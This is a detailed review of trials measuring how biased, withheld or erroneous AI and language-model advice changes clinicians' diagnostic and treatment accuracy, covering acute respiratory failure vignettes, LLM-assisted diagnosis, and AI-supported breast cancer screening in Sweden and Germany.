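A doctor on a hospital ward usually has more information than one tracing or image. Acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly fail to supply the blood with enough oxygen, has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient may have any combination of the three. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics (which remove excess fluid), and COPD with steroids.

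*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomized trial published in JAMA by a University of Michigan team, tested how deliberately misleading AI scores affect these diagnoses. Online, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states reviewed vignettes, which are short accounts of a patient, here including the history, examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of the three conditions was to be a cause.

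According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine vignettes: two without AI output, then six with it, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one, according to *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, trials.co's copy of the trial's public registry entry. With so few vignettes per clinician, the trial can estimate an average effect well but shows little about any individual clinician.

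### Scores that followed age, weight or an image filter

The researchers' biased models always gave a high score for one condition to patients with a particular feature, so the wrong scores were not random.

| Condition | Patients who always got a high score |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | Body mass index of 30 or more |
| Pneumonia | Aged 80 or over |
| COPD | Chest X-ray processed with a certain image filter |

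Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the standard model produced the scores for the other two conditions. Real systems can learn similar rules from their training data. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of heart failure in women in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If doctors have underdiagnosed it, a model trained on their records may learn that being female lowers the risk.

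About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation whenever the score for a condition was above 50 out of 100. The explanation was a heatmap over the X-ray showing which areas had most influenced the score. The researchers produced the biased pneumonia score by training a model to predict age and presenting its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The model's heatmap highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs.

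AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy with each kind of output. (It also gives the number of participants as 572, but the two groups in the trial, of 231 and 226, add up to 457.)

| AI output | Correct diagnoses | Change from unaided (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
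| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model reduced clinicians' correct answers by about 15%. Each judgment had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the clinicians lost about half of their advantage over that. With 231 clinicians and three biased scores each, the 11.3-point drop has a margin of error of at least about 4 points either way, even if every judgment was independent.

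The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy more than the standard model raised it, as AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) also notes. Based on these figures, AI without heatmaps would lower accuracy on average if more than a fifth of its scores were biased.

Sarah Jabbour, who led the trial, told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the strange heatmaps and disregard the scores. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*. Each group made fewer than 700 judgments with a biased score, so the data would also fit an improvement of about 7 points, though even that would have left much of the loss in place.

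Part of the explanation may be that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics. They were also clinicians who treat patients, not specialists in reading X-rays, and the researchers acknowledged that others might have understood the heatmaps better. But in the mammography pilot described earlier, heatmaps did not significantly reduce radiologists' errors either.

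Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. This is expected from the design, because the biased rules could only raise a score. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the opposite error, a falsely low score for a patient who is ill.

The 11.3-point fall only approximates the accuracy lost to wrong advice. A biased score was sometimes right, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia, and those cases would make the measured loss too small. The patients who triggered the bias may also have been harder to diagnose than the average patient in the unaided vignettes. If heart failure is harder to recognise in people with obesity, for example, some of the fall was due to the patients and not the AI.

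### Withholding the wrong predictions

If clinicians can't recognise wrong output, developers could try to hide it from them. In selective prediction, a system withholds predictions flagged as unreliable and leaves those decisions to the user. Researchers who estimate the benefit usually assume that users then decide as they would without AI. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

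The researchers used 45 cases based on real patients and a working model that predicted the same three conditions for each, which gave 135 predictions. They picked 28 of these, spread over 23 patients, on which the model was right only about 10% of the time. The model made these errors itself, but the researchers chose them deliberately. On the other 107 predictions, the model was right 91% of the time.

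Each clinician judged three cases without AI, then six with it. Three of the six included at least one of the 28 poor predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and the other 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the poor ones. On average, a clinician made fewer than two of the 28 difficult judgments without AI and between three and four with it.

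After giving their diagnoses, the clinicians chose treatments. The results below cover only the 28 judgments, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Result | No AI | Poor predictions shown | Poor predictions withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
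| Correct diagnoses | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Condition wrongly diagnosed | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |
| Condition missed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |

The poor predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points and diagnostic accuracy by 10, which are relative declines of 19% and 16%. Both losses were statistically significant even though the confidence intervals overlap widely. Much of the uncertainty in each percentage probably comes from how hard these few patients were to diagnose and treat. That affects all the conditions alike, so the differences between them are more certain than the percentages. An earlier version of the paper reports somewhat higher diagnostic accuracy (66% without the predictions and 56% with them) but the same 10-point loss.

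Withholding the predictions recovered only 5 of the 12 points of treatment accuracy lost. Unneeded treatment returned almost to its unaided level, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the poor predictions. The remaining 7-point shortfall in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was. The abstract reports this rise as a 35% increase, which is the relative change.

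Diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely, partly because clinicians made fewer false diagnoses than when working alone but missed more correct ones, and the two changes offset each other. Neither change was significant on its own, but both fit the pattern in the treatment decisions.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. The researchers had tried to prevent this by having clinicians in that group confirm, before starting, that a withheld prediction meant the model might or might not consider the condition present. The predictions still on screen may also have made the other conditions come to mind more easily. If the model gave heart failure a high score and withheld its score for pneumonia, a clinician might settle on heart failure and stop considering other diagnoses.

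The order of the cases may also explain the rise in missed treatments. Every clinician judged the unaided cases first, and missed treatments then rose by about the same amount in both AI groups. Clinicians may have become more reluctant to treat as the survey went on, whatever the AI displayed. Missed treatments did not rise on the 107 better predictions, but the AI was usually helping in those cases. The comparison between the two AI groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. It suggests that withholding poor predictions prevented unneeded treatment but did not reduce missed treatments.

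This test also favoured selective prediction because the researchers already knew which predictions were poor. A real system would have to estimate this, so it would hide some good predictions and show some bad ones.

Poor predictions harmed some groups of clinicians more than others. Seeing them lowered treatment accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, compared with 10 among physicians. Withholding the predictions restored 13 of the 18 points, but only 2 of the physicians' 10. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before lost 9 points and regained all of them when the predictions were withheld, while the others lost 12 and regained 3.

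Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and only 66 participants were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians with previous experience were also older and more often physicians. The question about experience was about decision-support tools in general, many of which don't use AI.

Clinicians rated the difficulty of the cases with poor predictions at only 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 4 when they worked alone and 1.20 when they saw the predictions. Yet even without AI, they made the wrong treatment decision more than a third of the time. Clinicians who find a case easy have little reason to look for a mistake in the AI's score.

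### From the gap to the loss

Both experiments measured clinicians' accuracy without AI, so we can estimate how much accuracy they lost with wrong advice by subtraction. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues lacked this baseline. For the withholding experiment, we can also calculate the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice, because Jabbour and colleagues report treatment accuracy on the 107 better predictions.

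| Correct treatment decisions | AI mostly right (107 predictions) | AI mostly wrong (28 predictions) | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 76% | 62% | 14 |
| With AI | 81% | 50% | 31 |
| Change (points) | +5 | −12 | |

Clinicians were 31 points more accurate when the AI was right than when it was wrong, a gap more than twice the 12 points they lost with wrong predictions. Of the other 19 points, 5 came from clinicians' gain with the better predictions, and 14 came from those cases being easier to begin with.

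The 12-point figure slightly understates the loss from wrong predictions, because about one in ten predictions in the "mostly wrong" group was right. If those right predictions helped as much as the better ones did, the loss on the wrong ones was about 14 points.

No clinician in the withholding experiment judged the same patient both with and without AI, so memory could not affect the result. Because the researchers assigned cases at random, the 28 judgments were about equally hard in each condition. This baseline is better than the JAMA trial's, which averaged over patients in general. But different people made the same judgment with and without AI, so this design needs hundreds of participants, while some imaging studies have used fewer than ten.

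Neither design removes doubt about which answers were correct. In the withholding experiment, at least four physicians read each patient's medical record and rated how likely each condition was, and the researchers converted the average rating into a yes or no. No definitive test settled the cases on which these physicians disagreed. The researchers picked the 28 predictions because they contradicted these verdicts, so, as with the disputed tissue slides, the verdict may be wrong in some cases rather than the model. The unaided clinicians also disagreed with the verdicts more often on these cases, though the cases may have been harder.

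Diagnostic accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two experiments, 11.3 and 10 points, even though one used built-in biases and the other used a working model's own errors. But the same team ran both experiments, on the same three conditions and with similar vignettes, so the results are not fully independent evidence.

### What vignettes leave out

The vignettes by Jabbour and colleagues contained far more clinical detail than those in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, in which 231 physicians judged X-rays for a collapsed lung knowing only the patient's age and main symptoms. Jabbour and colleagues revised their cases until the physicians who tried them out agreed that they held enough information for a diagnosis. Even so, a clinician reading a vignette can't examine the patient again or ask another question.

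The clinician also cannot order another test. The sample case published by Jabbour and colleagues has no result for BNP, a blood test that helps detect heart failure. On a ward, a doctor who doubted the AI's heart failure score could request that test or an ultrasound of the heart, so some wrong scores would lead to an extra test instead of a wrong treatment. But a doctor who believed the score might not order the test, and the mistake could last longer.

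Colleagues can catch errors too. In the Swedish study of ECGs, cardiologists corrected the computer's mistake every time a doctor consulted them. The JAMA trial's final vignette included a colleague's advice, but the colleague was hypothetical and could not answer questions. Hospital teams might therefore lose less accuracy than clinicians working alone, unless everyone on the team has seen the same AI score.

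The effect of time is harder to assess. Participants in the withholding experiment typically finished in about 20 minutes, including the instructions and a questionnaire, so they spent around two minutes on each case. Doctors on a ward can return to a patient hours later and see whether a treatment is working. But they also face interruptions and other patients, and an editorial accompanying the JAMA trial, quoted by AuntMinnie, argues that time pressure would probably make automation bias worse.

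A wrong answer in a survey also harms nobody. Participants in the withholding experiment received a $50 gift card for completing it, regardless of how well they did. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in clinical practice, clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate, which could change how much they rely on AI. Fear of missing something serious might also make them treat more readily than in a survey.

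Even the survey shows signs of such caution. Without AI, clinicians diagnosed an absent condition in 28% of the difficult judgments but treated one in 40%, so some were apparently treating conditions they thought unlikely. The researchers scored this as an error, but giving antibiotics while waiting for test results can be sensible when a patient is very ill. The loss of treatment accuracy therefore includes some defensible precautions as well as harmful mistakes.

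Researchers can't easily give clinicians deliberately wrong advice about real patients, so experiments with planted errors will probably keep using simulated cases. Studies of AI in actual care could show whether the same losses occur there. Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025) reviewed such studies, excluding simulations, in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* and described AI's effect in real clinical settings as still unclear.

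## Wrong diagnostic advice from language models

The AI in the acute-care experiments gave clinicians a score for each condition. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, give advice in prose and can support a wrong diagnosis with reasons that sound convincing.

The trial of 44 physicians that Sánchez describes tested wrong advice from a language model in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all of them had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered evaluating a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. Only one of the two groups received recommendations with planted errors, which affected three of the six vignettes.

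The physicians who received error-free advice had a mean diagnostic score of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points.

Physicians earned points toward these scores for plausible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, their final choice and the next steps they proposed, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025). The scores are therefore not percentages of correct diagnoses, and a physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis could still earn points for ordering a sensible test. The researchers also report how often the physicians' top diagnosis was right, which is closer to what the other experiments measured.

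### Errors in half of the vignettes

If the errors affected only the three flawed vignettes, the differences on those were twice as large as the averages over all six.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 vignettes | Adjusted difference, all six (points) | Implied difference, flawed three (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 | 28 |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 | 37 |

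The implied differences could be too large, because a physician who caught one of the errors may have stopped trusting ChatGPT on the sound vignettes too, and some of the 14 points would then come from those vignettes. The differences could also understate the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the other 30%, the difference in diagnostic scores on the flawed vignettes was about 40 points among those who consulted it.

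Even the 28 points are not a wrong-advice loss, because both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the figure includes whatever sound advice added.

Sound advice may have raised scores a lot. In a separate Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with AI training scored 71.4% when they could use a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources only, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If sound advice helped the 44 physicians as much, it would explain almost the whole 28-point difference, and those with flawed advice would have scored about as well as they would have without ChatGPT.

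This comparison is rough. Different physicians took part, and those with a language model scored much lower than the 44 physicians did with error-free advice, so the vignettes may have been harder or the marking stricter. Still, the comparison means that the trial of 44 physicians is compatible with either almost no wrong-advice loss or a large one. The trial clearly shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice. The acute-care experiments had unaided baselines, so they could show that flawed advice was also worse than none.

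The trial also does not show whether the AI course helped, because every participant had taken it and there were no untrained physicians for comparison.

An October 2026 preprint, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, also lacks a baseline. The 225 physicians in the study made correct decisions 83% of the time with sound advice and 25% of the time with deliberately harmful advice.

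*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested whether warnings help. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the vignettes again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each vignette, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

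If the benefit came entirely from the three flawed vignettes, it was about 15 points on those. But some of it may have come from the sound vignettes, where a green light could have encouraged physicians to accept good advice. The warnings may also work less well on natural errors, because other language models can probably detect a mistake that a researcher inserted more easily than one they would make themselves.

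### Wrong suggestions that doctors could not see

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) recorded what the AI would have advised even when the doctor could not see it. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose voices and answers came from a language model. The researchers chose difficult cases.

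An AI assistant listened to each conversation and produced possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to carry out. The researchers randomly decided whether the doctor would see these suggestions. The errors were the assistant's own. (One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes it.)

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it and in 47 of the 120 where they could not. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) if they could not.

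The hidden suggestions show how often doctors reach the assistant's wrong diagnosis without seeing it. The residents who made the computer's mistakes on electrocardiograms without seeing its interpretation showed the same pattern. At the hidden-suggestion rate of 40.4%, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, leaving about eight that the display might explain. Counting all 29 as automation bias would overstate the assistant's influence more than threefold.

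The doctor's and the assistant's diagnoses may have coincided so often because both had the same information. The assistant heard only the conversation, which the doctor led. If a doctor suspected a heart problem and asked about little else, the assistant would have had little reason to suggest anything else.

Doctors had 2.08 times the adjusted odds of giving the assistant's wrong diagnosis when it was visible (confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). The adjusted difference was 17.0 percentage points (−2.7 to 36.8). The result isn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a large increase in shared mistakes, no increase, or a slight decrease. But it isn't evidence that the doctors resisted bad advice, since most of the interval corresponds to an increase in shared mistakes.

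Randomization also only partly protects this comparison from bias, because the consultations in which the assistant was wrong may differ between the two conditions. Doctors who could see the assistant's questions may have asked them, and the patients' answers may have changed its diagnosis. The assistant was wrong about equally often in both conditions (36% and 39%), so this problem is probably small.

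A doctor who copies the assistant's wrong diagnosis might have made a different mistake without it, so not every shared wrong diagnosis is a lost correct one. Cusacovich and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the consultations where the assistant was wrong, but their totals allow an estimate. They give the number of correct first diagnoses in each condition, and the number of times doctors' first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion. If every correct first diagnosis matched the assistant's when the assistant was right, subtracting the second number from the total with the assistant gives the number of correct first diagnoses when it was wrong.

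| Doctors' first diagnosis correct | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suggestions hidden | 47 of 73 (64%) | 14 of 47 (30%) | 61 of 120 (51%) |
| Suggestions shown | 73 of 89 (82%) | 6 of 51 (12%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |
| Change (points) | +18 | −18 | +6 |

On this estimate, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by about 18 percentage points, a loss of 60% of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. The margin of error is at least 16 points either way, and it would be wider if it accounted for the small number of doctors. Doctors were about 70 points more accurate on cases the assistant got right than on cases it got wrong. Half of that gap existed even when doctors saw no advice, because the assistant made its mistakes on cases that doctors also found hard.

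Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the main result counted a case as correct if any of them was right. By that measure, their adjusted accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the assistant. As in the experiment on rashes, doctors could list the AI's suggestion and still keep their own, so this measure leaves out some of the harm to their first choice.

The researchers also found that the assistant lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter of the cases and raised it by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter. Regression towards the mean exaggerates this contrast, because the researchers measured a case's difficulty by how often unassisted doctors in the same experiment got it right, and on average only three of those doctors saw each case.

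### Lists, reasons and citations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's advice presented in one of three ways. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for the same 20 cases, which had a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in the advice.

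| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

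Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the diagnosis alone (last column). This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians recognise the model's errors. Part of the gain probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

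The lists of five diagnoses did worst, even though doctors use such lists themselves and Novotny and colleagues recommend them for ECG machines. Radiologists may have assumed that one of the five was right. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases in this format and on only four or five in the others, so the additional wrong answers may have been more tempting. Spitzer and colleagues count every answer that matched a wrong diagnosis as following the advice, including those that radiologists would have given without it.

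Citations may have a larger effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice was wrong, they resisted it 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation but only 35% of the time if it had one. Resistance rates like these normally cover only people who were right to begin with. If these do, physicians given wrong advice abandoned 8% of their right answers when it had no citation and 65% when it had one.

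Citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice that contradicted their own judgment (77% with citations, 34% without), so removing citations would lose some of this benefit. The supported and unsupported answers may have concerned different questions. A wrong answer that a real source seems to support may be more plausible than one without a source, whether or not the physician sees the citation.

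In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, physicians made 1,680 diagnoses before and after seeing a language model's advice. They corrected 435 mistakes and abandoned none of their 808 right answers. But these results combine right and wrong advice, and the model may seldom have been wrong on cases that physicians could diagnose alone. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists from a language model helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased output greatly reduced the benefit.

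### Autism referrals

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a simpler system than a chatbot. It uses the language model BioBERT only to label sentences in a child's records that match the criteria for autism in DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. It then applies a fixed rule to the number of criteria matched to suggest whether the child has autism.

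Twenty-one clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training, each decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation in four real cases, two with the system and two without. When they used the system, 62.5% of their decisions were right if its suggestion was right, and 40.0% were right if its suggestion was wrong.

The 22.5-point gap is very uncertain, because the 40.0% is four correct decisions out of ten and the system made errors on only two of the children. Clinicians could also move a slider to make the labelling stricter or more lenient. This could change the suggestion, so some may not have kept the wrong one on screen.

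When the system was wrong, trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, while the other clinicians got four out of six right. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in how the two groups responded to right and wrong suggestions, and take it as a sign that trainees rely too much on AI. Four decisions are too few to show this, though it may be true and would fit several of the imaging experiments.

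Without the system, clinicians were right in 66.7% of decisions across all cases, slightly more often than when they had a correct suggestion. The system was wrong about two children, and Leroy and colleagues give an unaided figure for only one of them, whom they call River. Three of six clinicians judged River correctly without the system and two of six with it, so the apparent loss of 17 percentage points comes from a single decision. The researchers had also accidentally left a sentence in River's notes stating that the child had autism.

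## Breast screening programmes that use AI

In the British eye-tracking experiment, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 points on cancers that the AI had missed. Real screening programmes have shown no such drop and have found more cancers with AI than without it. But their results are averages over all the women screened, and cases in which the AI misses a cancer are rare because few of the women have cancer.

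### How programmes use AI

In Germany, if either of the two radiologists who read a mammogram suspects cancer, they discuss the images with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. Programmes have added AI in several ways:

- triage, in which the AI's score determines whether one radiologist or two read the mammogram
- prompts that mark suspicious places
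- "normal" tags on mammograms that the AI rates as clearly unsuspicious
- a warning that appears when a radiologist dismisses a mammogram that the AI rates as highly suspicious
- an extra, independent reading by the AI

Some of these arrangements protect radiologists from the AI's mistakes. A warning that appears only after a radiologist's first answer can't influence that answer. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists didn't see the AI's results at all, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A high AI score sent the mammogram to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged it.

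Triage removes a safeguard, because a cancer with a low score gets one reader instead of two, and that reader may also take the score as reassurance. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study from March 2026 in which no radiologist read the two-thirds of mammograms that the AI rated as low-risk. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by almost as much. Leaving those mammograms unread removes the risk that the AI will mislead a reader, but also the chance that a reader will catch its mistakes.

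### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. The number of readings fell by 44%.

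Because screening can detect more cancers and still miss others, the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this outcome, and Sánchez gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

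| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it among the first 80,033 women.

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had tested whether they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. About 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with about 93 in the other group.

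The rise in sensitivity is a poorer guide than the interval-cancer rate to how many cancers readers missed, though it looks more impressive. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap between these figures, but many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Finding them still raises sensitivity. If the interval-cancer rate had been the same in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%.

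Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure, because some are invisible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that readers had clearly missed eight cancers and that another ten had shown small but significant signs. The other 28 included 19 that they could not see even in hindsight. These images came from tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices, so the proportions may differ for ordinary mammograms. If they are similar, more than half of MASAI's interval cancers are of little use in judging whether the AI misled anyone.

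### What the average could hide

How large a loss the Swedish result could hide depends on how many cancers the AI would have scored too low. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version used in MASAI on Norwegian mammograms. That version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening and 45.0% of the interval cancers. At those rates, 273 of the 358 cancers in MASAI's group without AI would have received the top score and 85 a lower one. The two radiologists found about 85% of those 273 cancers and 40% of the other 85.

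The table compares this estimate with two hypothetical outcomes for the same 358 cancers. AI support halves the number of low-scoring cancers found in one and does not reduce it in the other.

| Cancers found | Top AI score (273) | Lower AI score (85) | All 358 | Cancers missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI (estimate) | 231 (85%) | 34 (40%) | 265 (74%) | 93 |
| With AI, large loss | 258 (95%) | 17 (20%) | 275 (77%) | 83 |
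| With AI, no loss | 241 (88%) | 34 (40%) | 275 (77%) | 83 |

Both outcomes leave 83 interval cancers, almost exactly the number in MASAI's AI group. A 20-point loss is towards the upper end of the losses consistent with that number, because it requires readers to find 95% of the cancers with the top score. But the loss could be larger, allowing for chance.

Even if researchers knew how many low-scoring cancers the AI group had missed, they could not attribute the whole loss to wrong advice. A low score also means that only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and a second would have found some cancers that the first missed. MASAI compared two whole screening procedures and did not record what the single reader would have concluded from the same mammogram without seeing the AI's output.

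### German cancers that the AI tagged as normal

PRAIM, a non-randomised German study, provides more information about the AI's mistakes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the AI.

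The radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. The AI group consisted of women for whom at least one of the two readers used it. In 59% of these cases, only one reader saw the AI's results. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

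The AI tagged 57% of all the mammograms as normal. It also analysed the control group's mammograms, so the two groups can be compared on the ones it tagged.

| Mammograms tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

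The AI wrongly classed every cancer in this table as normal. If radiologists in the AI group had found these cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found 36 instead of 20. We would expect such a shortfall if the "normal" tag led them to overlook cancers. No other result from these programmes comes closer to measuring the accuracy radiologists lose when the AI is wrong.

This is still weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly 6% of the time. The radiologists also chose which viewer to use, sometimes after seeing the tag in their worklist. Some preferred the other viewer for suspicious images because it let them enlarge all four views at once. If a radiologist noticed something on a tagged mammogram and switched viewers, the cancer could be counted in the control group. If the tags had simply made radiologists dismiss more mammograms, tagged women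 in the AI group should also have had fewer consensus conferences and recalls, but they did not.

These counts also can't be converted into percentage points, because nobody knows how many cancers both groups missed. If there were 50 cancers per 100,000 tagged mammograms, radiologists found 47% of them in the control group and 26% in the AI group, a loss of 21 points. If there were 200, the loss was about 5 points. Follow-up for diagnoses lasted at least 200 days, long enough to record the cancers found at screening but not most interval cancers.

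Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those the AI did not classify. Clearly normal images probably take less time to read even without a tag, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may "exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls. The same bias could make readers less likely to recall a woman whose cancer the AI has missed.

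Missing all 20 of these cancers would hardly have changed the overall result, because they were only about 1% of the 1,679 found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would have increased by 16.7% instead of 17.6%.

### Warnings that radiologists accepted or rejected

In PRAIM, when a radiologist using the AI viewer judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed a warning and marked the suspicious region. This happened for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted the warning for 1,077 and rejected it for 1,156. Of the women whose warnings they accepted, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught some.

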